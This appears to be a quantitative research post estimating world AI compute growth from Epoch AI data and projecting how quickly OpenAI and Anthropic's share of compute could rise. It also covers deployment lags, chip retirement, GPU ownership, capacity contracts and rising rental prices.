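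The first three rows of this table are sums of the median estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026. The data for the last quarter of 2025 were incomplete then, so the 2025 row is instead based on Epoch AI's later estimate that new capacity grew 2.7× that year.

| Year | New capacity (million H100e) | Growth | Installed base at year end (million H100e) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | | 0.28 | |
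| 2023 | 1.29 | 4.6× | 1.57 | 5.6× |
| 2024 | 5.31 | 4.1× | 6.88 | 4.4× |
| 2025 | about 14.3 | 2.7× | about 21 | 3.1× |

The result for 2025 agrees with the published figures, in which the base tripled to roughly 20 million H100e. The growth rates for earlier years are less reliable because the database is incomplete. It has no chips from before 2022, which makes the 5.6× growth for 2023 too high, and it covers Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024.

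The makers behind the second gap accounted for 232,000 of the 925,000 H100e sold in the first quarter of 2024, or 25%, according to the medians in Epoch AI's own table. Epoch AI nevertheless considers the gap minor, saying these makers produced less than 10% of the total in early 2024. Their appearance in the data inflates the growth in 2024. New capacity from Nvidia and Google alone grew 3.1× in 2024, and in the first three quarters of 2025 it was again 3.1× that of the same quarters of 2024. Much of the apparent drop from 4.1× to 2.7× therefore comes from a change in coverage rather than a slowdown.

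Growth in 2025 is less affected. If the missing makers also had a 25% share before 2024, the base at the end of 2024 was about half a million H100e larger than in the table, and it grew 2.9× in 2025 instead of 3.1×.

### Why the installed base can outgrow sales

How long the base can outgrow new capacity depends on how much of the base is new. Suppose that new capacity is 1 in the first year and then grows 2.5× every year, starting from nothing:

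| Year | New capacity | Installed base | Latest year's part of the base | Growth of the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 71% | 3.5× |
| 3 | 6.25 | 9.75 | 64% | 2.8× |
| 4 | 15.6 | 25.4 | 62% | 2.6× |
| 5 | 39.1 | 64.4 | 61% | 2.5× |

To put this in a formula, let *S* be the installed base at the end of a year, *A* the new capacity added during that year, and *g* the multiple by which new capacity grows in the next year. The next year then adds *gA* to a base of *S*, so

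growth of the base = (*S* + *gA*) ÷ *S* = 1 + *g* × (*A* ÷ *S*)

After a sales boom, most of the base is less than a year old, so *A* ÷ *S* is high and the base keeps growing faster than sales. The ratio gradually settles at 1 − 1/*g*, which is 60% when *g* is 2.5. From then on, the base grows exactly as fast as sales.

This explains the 2025 figures. At the end of 2024, that year's chips made up 77% of the base (5.31 ÷ 6.88). New capacity grew 2.7× in 2025, so the base grew 1 + 2.7 × 0.77 = 3.1×. At the end of 2025, that year's chips made up a smaller share, about 68%. If new capacity grows 2.5× in 2026, the base will grow 1 + 2.5 × 0.68 = 2.7×.

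The installed base would grow more slowly in 2026 even if sales kept growing at their recent rate. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected world compute to grow roughly 3× in 2026, about as fast as in 2025. That would require new capacity to grow 3.0× in 2026, clearly faster than its recent trend.

### Reconciling the published growth rates

The published estimates of world growth differ in the quantity they measure and the period they cover:

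| Growth | Quantity | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3× a year | Installed base, Nvidia only | Since 2019 |
| 3.3× a year | Quarterly sales | Since 2022 (published January 2026) |
| roughly 6× | Quarterly sales | 2023 |
| 2.5× a year | Quarterly sales | Since 2024 (published October 2026) |
| 2.7× | Yearly sales | 2025 against 2024 |
| about 3× | Installed base | End of 2024 to end of 2025 |
| 2.6× | Installed base | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 |

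Epoch AI presents the 3.3× figure as growth in total available computing capacity, but obtained it by fitting an exponential trend to the computing power sold each quarter. The 90% interval is 2.7× to 4.1×. Growth in sales slowed over the period. Third-quarter sales were 5.3× those of a year earlier in 2023, 3.5× in 2024 and 2.9× in 2025. A single trend from 2022 onwards averages the faster growth after ChatGPT's release with the slower growth that followed.

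The later estimate of 2.5× excludes the boom. Most of the drop from 3.3× to 2.5× already appears in the January data, so it doesn't indicate a sharp slowdown during 2026. In those data, quarterly sales rose from 0.92 million H100e at the start of 2024 to 3.89 million in the third quarter of 2025, which is 4.2× in a year and a half, or 2.6× a year.

The 2.6× in the last row, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, measures the growth of the installed base, because according to iXBT it compares all the chips sold up to each date. At that rate, the 12.6 million H100e sold by mid-2025 would grow to about 33 million by mid-2026.

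About 20 million of those were sold within the year, compared with 9.0 million the year before. New capacity therefore grew about 2.2×, somewhat less than the trend of 2.5×. This calculation is indirect, and Epoch AI may have revised its mid-2025 estimate since January. But the result is consistent with Epoch AI's finding of some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024. That evidence isn't statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has begun to ship its next generation, Rubin, but had not yet recorded any revenue from it in the quarter ending in July 2026.

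If new capacity grows between 2.2× and 2.5× in 2026, the world will have bought 53 to 57 million H100e by the end of the year, and the base will have grown 2.5× to 2.7×.

Totals also need the date they refer to. In January 2026 The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world total above 15 million H100e, and in May Epoch AI gave 20 million. The difference doesn't measure growth over those four months, because in January Nvidia had published results only through October 2025, and the 20 million refers to the end of December 2025.

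### How much one quarter can reveal

The total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. The number of chips rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000, so the average chip must have become about 1.2 times as powerful (2 ÷ 1.65), rising from about 2.1 to 2.5 H100e.

Doubling every quarter would mean growth of 16× a year, which nobody expects. A trend of 2.5× a year is 26% a quarter. The jump is still large enough to affect the world total. The world added roughly 6 million H100e per quarter in the first half of 2026, so an extra million from one supplier raises quarterly sales by about a sixth.

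New products often cause such jumps. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of a new TPU, version 8i, during the quarter, along with Jalapeno, the first chip that OpenAI designed for itself. Jalapeno does not belong to any of the six makers that Epoch AI's methodology covers. If developers come to rely on their own chips, the database will understate growth until Epoch AI adds those chips.

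The total for all makers also grows unevenly. It grew by 43% in the first quarter of 2025, when Blackwell sales rose sharply, and by only 12% in the second. Those rates would multiply the total by 4.2 and 1.6 if each continued for a year. The true variation could be larger, since Epoch AI has to spread some yearly or half-yearly totals evenly over quarters. Its Amazon estimate, for example, is 125,000 Trainium2 chips in every quarter of 2024. A change in trend would therefore take several quarters to show up reliably.

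### Chips sold and chips running

The database counts chips that are ready for installation, which may not run until months later. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave had cut this to weeks by late 2025. Nvidia may also record a sale before a cloud company receives the chips, for example when it sells them to a server maker.

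With a deployment lag of one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 are those sold by the end of September. Applying the same lag to the previous year gives a growth rate for running chips:

| Deployment lag | Running at end of 2024 (million H100e) | Running at end of 2025 (million H100e) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | about 21 | 3.1× |
| One quarter | 5.0 | 16.5 | 3.3× |
| Two quarters | 3.6 | 12.6 | 3.5× |

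These sums match Epoch AI's rounded estimates of 16 million running chips with a lag of one quarter and 12 million with a lag of two. The choice of lag changes the size of the operational base by almost a third, but has much less effect on its growth. Growth is slightly higher with the longer lag because it covers an earlier period, when the base was growing faster.

The estimates for OpenAI and other developers refer mostly to running chips, so the comparable world growth rate for 2025 is 3.3× to 3.5× rather than 3.1×. The developers' lead in growth is therefore a little smaller than the headline figures suggest.

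A lag that changes during the year has a much stronger effect. If it fell from two quarters to one during 2025, the operational base grew from 3.6 to 16.5 million H100e, or 4.6×. If it rose from one quarter to two, the base grew only 2.5×. CoreWeave's experience suggests that the lag fell, while the reported trouble with overheating Blackwell racks suggests that it rose, at least in early 2025. Without better data on installation times, growth in running chips is much less certain than growth in sales. Delays in completing data centres or connecting them to power would also slow the operational base's growth without slowing sales.

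### Retirement of old chips

Epoch AI does not subtract chips that their owners have scrapped or switched off. How long AI chips last is controversial, and Epoch AI considers three to six years likely. The omission hardly matters at present, because even if every chip stopped running after exactly three years, only those sold before 2024 would be lost by the end of 2026. These total 1.57 million H100e, or about 3% of everything sold by the end of 2026.

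Old chips count for so little because sales have grown so fast. When sales grow by a factor *g* each year and chips last *L* years, the retired part of all the capacity ever sold is

retired part = *g*^(−*L*)

If sales grow 2.5× a year, that is 6% for a life of three years and 0.4% for a life of six. If sales grew only 1.5× a year, the figures would be 30% and 9%. In Epoch AI's older series for Nvidia alone, where computing power grew 2.3× a year, older generations tended to fall below half of the total about four years after they were introduced.

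As long as sales grow at a steady rate and chip lifespans don't change, retiring old chips makes the base smaller but doesn't change its growth rate. Retirement starts to affect the growth rate once sales growth slows. If annual sales stopped growing and chips lasted four years, the base would level off after four years at four times annual sales, because every new chip would then replace an old one.

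### Growth in other units

All of these rates measure peak 8-bit operations, which don't account for memory. An H100 and an H200 each count as one H100e, although the H100 has 80 GB of memory and the H200 has 141 GB. Nvidia doesn't report their sales separately, so Epoch AI has to model the switch from the H100 to the H200 with a curve through six public data points to estimate the memory bandwidth of all chips shipped.

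In the year after mid-2025, the installed base's capacity for running AI agents, which depends heavily on memory, grew 4.6×, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6×. If both started at 1, the new chips added 3.6 units of agent capacity and 1.6 units of compute. Per H100e, they therefore provided 2.25 times as much agent capacity as the average older chip (3.6 ÷ 1.6). This lead is larger than the ratio of the two growth multiples, which is about 1.8 (4.6 ÷ 2.6).

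Such a lead raises growth only while the better chips are becoming the bulk of the base. Suppose that new capacity grows another 2.5× in the year to mid-2027, with no further improvement in agent capacity per H100e. That year would add 4.0 units of compute to a base of 2.6, and 9.0 units of agent capacity to a base of 4.6. Compute would grow 2.5× and agent capacity 3.0×, so most of the difference between the two rates would disappear within a year. A new generation with a similar lead, possibly Rubin, could widen the difference again.

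## Turning two growth rates into a changing share

The leading developers' share of world compute rises whenever their compute grows faster than the world total. Let *gL* be the annual multiple of the leaders' compute, *gW* the annual multiple of the world's running compute, and *s0* the leaders' share at the start. After *t* years the leaders' compute has grown by a factor of *gL*^*t* and the world's by *gW*^*t*, so the share is

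*s*(*t*) = *s0* × (*gL* ÷ *gW*)^*t*

In May 2026, Epoch AI offered what it called a naive illustration for OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4 ÷ 3 each year:

- it doubles to 40% in ln 2 ÷ ln(4 ÷ 3) = 2.4 years
- after five years it is 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^5 = 84%
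- it would reach 100% in ln 5 ÷ ln(4 ÷ 3) = 5.6 years

Epoch AI rounds the first two results to 2.5 years and about 80%.

The leaders' share of world compute doubles much more slowly than the leaders' compute or the world's. At 4× a year, the leaders' compute doubles 2 times a year, and at 3× the world's doubles 1.58 times. The share therefore doubles 0.42 times a year, or once every 2.4 years. Because that rate is a small difference between two larger numbers, a modest error in either growth rate changes it a lot.

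### Why the limit comes before 100%

The projection breaks down before the share reaches 100%, because the leaders run out of new chips to buy. Here is the same illustration year by year, with the world's compute starting at 100 units:

| End of year | World | Leaders | Everyone else | Leaders' share | Leaders' share of the year's additions | Growth of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
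| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% | | |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 220 | 27% | 30% | 2.75× |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 580 | 36% | 40% | 2.64× |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 1,420 | 47% | 53% | 2.45× |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 2,980 | 63% | 71% | 2.10× |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 3,820 | 84% | 95% | 1.28× |
| 6 | 72,900 | 81,920 | −9,020 | 112% | 126% | |

In the fifth year, the leaders need 95% of the compute the world adds. In the sixth they need 126%, which is possible only if they also take over chips that others are already using.

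A general formula follows from the same subtraction. If the world has *W* units of compute at the start of a year, it adds *W* × (*gW* − 1) during the year. The leaders have *sW* and add *sW* × (*gL* − 1). Dividing the second by the first gives

leaders' share of additions = *s* × (*gL* − 1) ÷ (*gW* − 1)

where *s* is their share at the start of the year. At 4× against 3×, the last factor is 3 ÷ 2, so the leaders' share of additions is always 1.5 times their share of the installed base. They need every new chip once they hold two thirds of the base, which happens after ln(0.667 ÷ 0.2) ÷ ln(4 ÷ 3) = 4.2 years.

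Everyone else's compute has to shrink after that. Their annual multiple is

growth of everyone else = (*gW* − *s* × *gL*) ÷ (1 − *s*)

If the leaders' compute grows 4× a year and the world's grows 3×, compute in the rest of the world grows 2.75× a year when the leaders hold 20% of the total, 2× when they hold 50%, and not at all when they hold two thirds. If the leaders start at 20%, the rest of the world's compute more than doubles in each of the first four years, although the leaders account for 71% of the compute added in the fourth.

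Unlike the 100% limit, the additions limit can be exceeded, because existing chips can change hands. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 gave the top two more compute without anyone making new chips. But Epoch AI notes that long-term contracts already tie up much of the cloud compute that the top two don't use. A projection that relies on other users giving up their chips needs an explanation of who they are and why they would sell.

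The exact timing depends on whether one counts by the year or from moment to moment. The 4.2 years mark the start of a twelve-month period in which the leaders need as much compute as the whole world adds. Early in that period they need less than all of it, and later they need more. With continuous growth, their share of additions at any moment is

*s* × ln *gL* ÷ ln *gW*

which is 1.26 times their share of the base at 4× against 3×. It reaches 100% when they hold 79% of the base, after 4.8 years. At that point everyone else's compute peaks at about 50 times its starting size, and it would then have to fall to zero in less than ten months. Annual accounting suits this industry somewhat better, since companies sign contracts for capacity a year or more ahead, but the difference between the two answers is only about seven months.

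### Other pairs of growth rates

The two multiples matter separately for the additions limit, whereas only their ratio matters for the share. The table starts from 20% in each case:

| Leaders against world | Share doubles in | Share reaches 100% after | Share at which leaders need all additions | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× against 3× | 2.4 years | 5.6 years | 67% | 4.2 years |
| 4× against 2.5× | 1.5 years | 3.4 years | 50% | 1.9 years |
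| 3× against 2.5× | 3.8 years | 8.8 years | 75% | 7.2 years |

Lowering the world's multiple from 3× to 2.5× more than halves the time until the leaders need every new chip. Their share rises faster, and the share at which this happens is lower because the world adds fewer chips.

For the world, 2.5× is the more current figure, close to the 2.6× in Epoch AI's latest yearly comparison of the installed base. It is less clear that the leaders are still quadrupling. Weighting Epoch AI's growth rates for compute spending, 3× for OpenAI and 4× for Anthropic, by each company's compute at the end of 2025 gives

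(1.74 × 3 + 1.19 × 4) ÷ (1.74 + 1.19) = 3.4×

This is growth in dollars, and compute may have grown more slowly because rents were rising. If compute grew 3.4×, the ratio to the world's 2.6× would be 1.31, very close to the 1.33 in Epoch AI's illustration. The additions limit would again be a share of two thirds (1.6 ÷ 2.4), and the leaders would reach it from 20% in 4.5 years instead of 4.2. So the illustration may still be about right for the share, even though both of its growth rates now look too high.

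Leaders reach their limit sooner if they can get only part of the compute added each year. If they can get at most half, the critical share halves. When leaders' compute grows 4× a year and the world's grows 3×, the critical share falls from 67% to 33%, which leaders reach in 1.8 years. If the world's compute grows 2.5× instead, the critical share is 25%, which they reach in about six months.

### Where the share starts

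On Epoch AI's medians for the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 2.93 million H100e, and all five leading developers had 6.13 million. Their shares of the world's compute depend on the deployment lag:

| World total | OpenAI and Anthropic | All five leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million (no deployment lag) | 15% | 31% |
| 16 million (one quarter) | 18% | 38% |
| 12 million (two quarters) | 24% | 51% |

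The first row is almost certainly too low, because it compares chips that developers are running with chips that may not be installed yet. The middle row best matches Epoch AI's model of OpenAI's fleet, which has a median lag of one quarter. It also falls within the 15% to 20% that Epoch AI gave for the top two in May. If their share was 18% at the end of 2025 and grew by a third a year, it would have been about 20% by the time Epoch AI published its illustration.

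The last row probably overstates the top two's share, because a longer lag reduces the number of running chips in the world but also means OpenAI had fewer of the latest ones. In Epoch AI's model, uncertainty about the lag alone can lower the fleet's compute per watt by about 17%. That would reduce OpenAI's total to about 1.45 million H100e and the top two's share from 24% to 22%, before any similar correction for Anthropic.

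Adding medians gives only a rough total. The median of a sum is not generally the sum of the medians, and it tends to be higher when errors can be larger upwards than downwards, as they can for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. The 90% intervals can't simply be added either, because that assumes both companies are at the low ends of their ranges together or at the high ends together. It would give the top two between 2.1 and 3.9 million H100e. If the errors are independent, a more reasonable range is about 2.3 to 3.6 million, or 15% to 23% of 16 million. The true range is somewhat wider because the errors aren't fully independent, since both estimates depend on assumptions about Nvidia's chips.

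The definition of a developer's compute matters about as much. Including the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models could raise the top two developers' share from 18% to about 21%.

For all five developers together, the limit is much closer. If they start from a 38% share and their compute grows 4× a year while the world's grows 3×, they would need every new chip after 1.9 years, near the end of 2027. If the world's compute grows only 2.5× a year, that would happen after seven months, in the middle of 2026. And if they already had 51% at the end of 2025, they could not quadruple in 2026 while the world grew 2.5× unless everyone else's compute shrank. So it's unlikely that all five are still quadrupling together.

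The same estimates show how the share moved in 2025. With a one-quarter lag, the top two's share rose from 12% to 18%, and they took about 20% of the year's additions (in millions of H100e):

(2.93 − 0.595) ÷ (16.5 − 5.0) = 20%

All five developers took about 41%, and their share rose from 29% to 37%. The top two therefore gained share faster than the other three, and about half of their gain came from Anthropic.

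### From a share of additions to a share of the base

Forecasters often talk about who will get next year's chips instead of how fast each fleet will grow. A share of additions can be turned into a share of the installed base with a weighted average:

share at year end = (1 ÷ *gW*) × share at year start + (1 − 1 ÷ *gW*) × share of additions

When the world's compute grows 2.5× a year, a developer's share at the end of the year is a weighted average of its share at the start (40%) and its share of the compute added during the year (60%). Because most of the compute is new, a change in who buys the chips soon changes who has the compute.

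An example comes from Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, an interview from August 2026 with Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis. Patel expects the two companies to take about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and 40% to 50% in 2027, based on contracts they have already signed. If their compute kept tripling in gigawatts, he thinks they would need 70% to 80% of the additions in 2028. Starting from 18% at the end of 2025, with 45% as the middle of his range for 2027 and 75% for 2028, the weighted average gives:

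| Year | Share of additions | Share of the base at year end | Leaders' annual multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30% | 25% | 3.5× |
| 2027 | 45% | 37% | 3.7× |
| 2028 | 75% | 60% | 4.0× |

This agrees with Patel's claim that the two would control most of the world's usable computing power towards the end of 2028. The claim is demanding, because their growth would have to speed up each year while the world's stayed at 2.5×.

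The calculation treats Patel's shares of gigawatts as shares of H100e, which is fair if the two companies get the same mix of new chips as other buyers. Patel says new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. The companies that expanded most recently therefore have a larger share of total computing power than of electrical power, but the efficiency gain doesn't change any company's share of a year's additions.

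On Patel's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic would need more new capacity to triple again in 2028 than he expects the whole world to add that year. He supposes that the world adds 30 GW in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and roughly 70 GW in 2028, with an upper bound of about 80 GW for 2028. If each company has 6 GW at the end of 2026, tripling takes the pair from 12 GW to 36 GW in 2027 and to 108 GW in 2028. The increase in 2027 is 24 GW, or 48% of the additions, which matches his range. The increase in 2028 is 72 GW, compared with expected additions of 70 GW. Even to reach the 100 GW that he and his host discuss, the two companies would need to add 64 GW in 2028, or 91% of the expected additions and 80% of the upper bound. Patel doubts that they could buy so much, because prices would jump and the cloud companies might not want to sell.

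OpenAI's forecasts imply a much slower rise, with the two companies together reaching about 20 GW at the end of 2027, compared with 30 GW or more on Patel's figures. If the two have 10 to 12 GW at the end of 2026, they would add only 7 to 10 GW in 2027, or 14% to 20% of the 50 GW that Patel supposes. OpenAI's forecasts are at least three months older than the interview, and its view of a competitor may be biased, but the gap is too large to treat the 40% to 50% figure as settled. Differing definitions may also explain part of the gap. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel counts the capacity that Amazon uses to serve Anthropic's models as Anthropic's, and he doesn't specify whether his gigawatts cover the computing equipment alone or whole facilities.

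### Which inputs matter most

The time until the leaders need every new chip depends on the starting share and both growth rates:

time = ln[(*gW* − 1) ÷ (*s0* × (*gL* − 1))] ÷ ln(*gL* ÷ *gW*)

The next table changes one input of Epoch AI's illustration at a time. The original inputs of 20%, 4× and 3× give 4.2 years.

| Input | 10% lower | 10% higher | Plausible range | Time over that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
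| Starting share (20%) | 4.6 years | 3.9 years | 15% to 24% | 5.2 to 3.6 years |
| Leaders' multiple (4×) | 7.4 years | 2.8 years | 3.5× to 4.5× | 9.0 to 2.6 years |
| World's multiple (3×) | 2.6 years | 7.0 years | 2.5× to 3.3× | 1.9 to 7.0 years |

The upper value for the world is Epoch AI's older estimate of growth since 2022, and slower growth seems more likely in the future. The range for leading developers is narrower than the full range of estimates for 2025.

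Both growth rates matter far more than the starting share. An error in the starting share moves the date by a fixed amount, and even an error of a factor of two moves it by only the share's doubling time, 2.4 years. An error in a growth rate changes how quickly the share rises every year. Slower growth by the leaders also moves the date more than equally faster growth does, because the time grows without limit as the two rates approach each other. A multiple of 3.5× for the leaders instead of 4× delays the date by nearly five years, while 4.5× brings it forward by a year and a half.

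The formula's result depends heavily on the starting share and the two growth rates. If the leaders start with 24% of the world's compute and grow 4.5× a year while the world grows 2.5×, they need every new chip after one year. If they start with 15% and grow 3.5× a year while the world grows 3.3×, they reach that point after 31 years, by which time the growth rates would have changed for other reasons.

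These extremes exaggerate the uncertainty, because some errors affect both rates in the same direction. When Blackwell chips arrived in bulk in 2025, they raised the compute per watt of both OpenAI's fleet and the world's. An assumption that overstates Blackwell's effect on one rate probably also overstates it on the other, so much of the error cancels in the ratio. It's therefore better to estimate the ratio from shares measured consistently than to combine growth rates from different sources.

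The range for 2025 is still wide. With Epoch AI's preferred estimates, the top two developers' share of the world's running compute grew by a factor of about 1.5. If OpenAI's compute is instead estimated from its cloud bill at both dates, the top two's share grew from 14% to 17%, a factor of 1.2, and OpenAI's share would have stayed at about 10%. A share of 18% would take 3.8 years to double at a factor of 1.2 a year, and 1.7 years at 1.5.

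One more year of comparable data would therefore be more useful than a better estimate of today's share. If the top two had 18% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 and the world total grew 2.5× in 2026, their share would reach 29% by the end of the year if their compute grew 4×, but only 22% if it grew 3×. Their share of the compute added that year would differ even more, at 36% and 24%. Patel's estimate of 30% is halfway between those last two figures.

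### What gives way

If the leaders' share of the world's compute stays constant, their compute grows by the same annual multiple as the world's. So once their share stops rising, either their growth falls to the world's rate, the world's growth rises to theirs, or the two meet in between. Epoch AI describes the coming change as frontier AI slowing its compute growth, dominating the industry, or both. But dominating the industry only postpones the slowdown, because even a developer that had all of the world's compute could grow no faster than the world total.

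To match the leaders' growth, the world's installed base would have to quadruple in the next year, which would require a jump in chip sales. The size of the jump depends on how much of the base is new. If the base has been tripling every year, the latest year's chips make up two thirds of it, and new capacity would have to grow 4.5× (1 + 4.5 × 0.667 = 4). If the base has been growing 2.5× a year, the latest year's chips make up 60% of it, and new capacity would have to grow 5×. After the jump, new capacity would have to keep growing 4× a year, well above the 2.5× that Epoch AI finds since 2024. New capacity grew faster than 4× in 2023, but from a base less than a tenth as large as today's.

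The world's rate isn't independent of the leaders' rate, either. It is an average of the leaders' growth and everyone else's, weighted by their shares:

*gW* = *s* × *gL* + (1 − *s*) × (growth of everyone else)

In Epoch AI's illustration, the world's compute keeps growing 3× a year while everyone else's growth slows. One could equally assume that everyone else keeps growing at the initial 2.75× a year and the leaders still quadruple. The leaders' share then reaches 62% after five years instead of 84%, and it never reaches 100%. The world's growth rises from 3× to 3.5× a year, and after five years its total compute is 36% larger than in the illustration.

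Which version is closer to the truth depends on whether chip makers can produce more chips when a leading developer orders more. If they can, the leaders' orders raise the world's growth too. If factories are already at full capacity, the developer gets its chips by outbidding someone else, and the world's total stays the same. Over a year or two, the second seems the better description, since a new factory takes years to build. Epoch AI considers the two companies the most likely cause of the rise in GPU rents in early 2026, which fits the second version because prices should rise when buyers compete for a supply that can't expand quickly.

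### A share that levels off

A constant ratio is also misleading about how the growth would end. It implies that the leaders would quadruple their compute every year until they were taking every new chip, and then slow down suddenly. If the leaders' compute had been growing 4× a year and the world's 3×, and the leaders kept taking every new chip, their growth would drop from 4× in one year to 3.25× in the next and 3.1× in the year after. A gradual slowdown is more plausible, because each additional share of the supply is likely to be harder to obtain than the last.

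A simple way to model this is an S-shaped curve that rises towards a ceiling *K*. On a logistic curve, the standard form, the ratio of the share already taken to the share still available,

*s* ÷ (*K* − *s*)

grows by the same factor every year. Take a ceiling of 60%, purely as an example. A share of 20% leaves 40% available, so the ratio starts at 0.5. If the leaders quadruple their compute in the first year while the world's triples, their share becomes 26.7% and the ratio 0.8, which is 1.6 times as high. Multiplying the ratio by 1.6 every year gives the rest of the curve. The leaders' growth in any year is then the world's growth times the growth of their share:

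*gL* = *gW* × (share at year end ÷ share at year start)

The table also shows that if the world's compute grows 2.5× a year, the ratio grows 2.3× a year.

| End of year | Share, world at 3× | Leaders' growth | Share, world at 2.5× | Leaders' growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | | 20% | |
| 1 | 27% | 4.0× | 32% | 4.0× |
| 2 | 34% | 3.8× | 43% | 3.4× |
| 3 | 40% | 3.6× | 51% | 3.0× |
| 4 | 46% | 3.4× | 56% | 2.7× |
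| 5 | 50% | 3.3× | 58% | 2.6× |

In both cases the leaders' growth begins to slow in the second year, long before their share nears the ceiling. Their share of additions stays below 60%, so everyone else's compute keeps growing, at about 2.7× a year in the first case.

Small yearly slowdowns in the leaders' growth compound. Over five years, steady quadrupling would multiply the leaders' compute by 1,024. If their share levels off instead, their compute grows 612-fold when the world's compute triples every year, and 284-fold when it grows 2.5× a year. The last two figures differ mainly because of the world's growth rate, since the leaders end with between 50% and 58% of the total in both cases.

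The height of the ceiling matters less at first. With the world at 3×, a ceiling of 40% lowers the leaders' growth to 3.3× in the third year, and a ceiling of 90% lowers it to 3.7×. Someone unsure about the ceiling can therefore still make a fair projection for two or three years.

Such a slowdown would be hard to detect at first. In the first case, the leaders' multiple falls from 4.0× to 3.8× in a year, a change much smaller than the gap between the two available estimates of OpenAI's growth in 2025, 3.2× and 4.5×. The leaders' share of additions would be easier to track because it would rise from 30% to 37% in the same year, and part of that rise would be visible in large contracts before the chips are running.

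## Finding where a larger share could come from

OpenAI and Anthropic used about 18% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. To increase that share much further, they have to get chips that other users also want, and some of those users would give up those chips much more readily than others.

### Who uses the rest

Epoch AI hasn't attempted a full breakdown of the compute outside the leading developers, but a partial one is possible. It subtracts Epoch AI's estimates for the labs at Google and Meta from those companies' running fleets. For Chinese companies, it uses the share of just over 5% given in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The world total here is 16 million H100e, which assumes a deployment lag of one quarter.

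| User, end of 2025 | Million H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2.9 | 18% |
| Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, SpaceXAI | 3.2 | 20% |
| Google Cloud, apart from DeepMind's models | 1.1 | 7% |
| Google's search, advertising and other internal uses | 0.7 | 5% |
| Meta's recommendation and advertising systems | 0.8 | 5% |
| Chinese companies' own chips | 0.8 | 5% |
| Everyone else | 6.4 | 40% |

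The table counts some chips twice, because Anthropic rents part of Google Cloud's capacity. Correcting this would increase the last row by at most about 0.65 million H100e, which is all the compute Anthropic had outside Amazon's Trainium chips.

The last row is the largest and the least understood. Epoch AI names likely users but gives no figures for them: smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models (which anyone may download and run), and work on images, audio, biology and robotics. A few parts have reported or estimated sizes. Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models may take around 0.4 million H100e. Epoch AI says Tesla reported 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025, and estimates that smugglers brought between 0.3 and 1.6 million H100e into China in 2024 and 2025.

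Much of the computing in this row probably runs on rented chips, which a higher bidder could get when the contracts end. The chips that Google and Meta use for their core businesses are harder to get. Meta's advertising brings in over $200 billion a year, and the company credits AI recommendations with much of a 30% rise in the time people spend on Instagram videos. Meta would give up those chips only for a very high rent.

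### Few owners, many users

Ownership is far more concentrated than use. According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about 25%. CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips), had about 0.85 million H100e, or 4%.

These figures are compatible because most large owners also rent out compute. Every hyperscaler except Meta runs a large cloud business. Some chips are rented out more than once. Microsoft, itself a cloud company, was almost certainly the customer behind 45% of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026. Meta owns about a tenth of the world's AI compute and still rents more from Google, Oracle, and the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius.

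Concentrated ownership can let the top two add a gigawatt or more through a single contract with one owner. It also makes them dependent on a handful of companies, several of which build competing models.

The concentration may have peaked. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026 came mainly from customers other than the hyperscalers. But neoclouds also rent to the leading developers, so this does not necessarily mean that use is becoming more dispersed. OpenAI, for example, signed contracts worth $22 billion with CoreWeave in 2025.

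### Contracts for future capacity

OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their growth by reserving data centres before they are built. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* lists Anthropic's ten-year agreement with Amazon for up to 5 GW, worth over $100 billion, and about 3.5 GW from Google and Broadcom between 2027 and 2031. In September 2026, IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over ten years. UA.News later put the company's commitments at up to $567 billion.

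The money committed in such deals may not cover all the gigawatts announced. OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill was $16.3 billion for an average of about 1.25 GW, or roughly $13 billion a year per gigawatt. Even at half that price, $100 billion would pay for 5 GW for only about three years. Unless the Amazon commitment is much larger than the disclosed minimum, Anthropic's firm order is well below the "up to 5 GW" it may take.

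### Outbidding other renters

A developer that needs chips sooner has to rent what is available now, and that became expensive in 2026. The price series differ a lot:

- An H100 rented for just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 in August, according to Silicon Data figures in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). A B200 went from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80.
- By late October, H100 rents had risen 35% since January, B200 rents 120% and H200 rents 160%, according to data from Ornn in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.
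- Nebius raised its list price on 1 October from $3.85 to $4.50 for an H100 and from $7.15 to $8.50 for a B200, as Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports.
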